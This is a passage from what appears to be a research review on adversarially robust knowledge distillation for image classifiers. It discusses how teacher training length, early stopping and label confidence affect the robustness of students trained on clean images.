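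The memorised-noise explanation fits clean distillation less well, because the hard images are hard only under attack. A student trained on clean images can usually fit them with non-robust patterns that also work on new photographs, so it has less need to memorise anything. Lee and Chung's proof assumes data with robust features and random noise but no non-robust features, so it doesn't cover what is probably the main danger for a clean-distilled student.

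*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) distilled an adversarially trained ResNet-18 into another ResNet-18 using only clean images. The student's robustness depended strongly on how long the teacher had trained, and the study settled on a checkpoint from epoch 40. Maroto and colleagues found that stopping the teacher early made ARD-style students more robust, and they suggest that a teacher memorises its training images and grows more confident late in training. The 2021 result shows that how long the teacher trains matters with clean inputs too, but it doesn't separate the effect of confidence from the effects of other changes during training.

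Lee and Chung's fifteen teachers would allow a better test, because their students' scores on perturbed inputs already exist. If confident labels are the main problem in both settings, the teachers should rank in roughly the same order under clean distillation, with much wider gaps between them.
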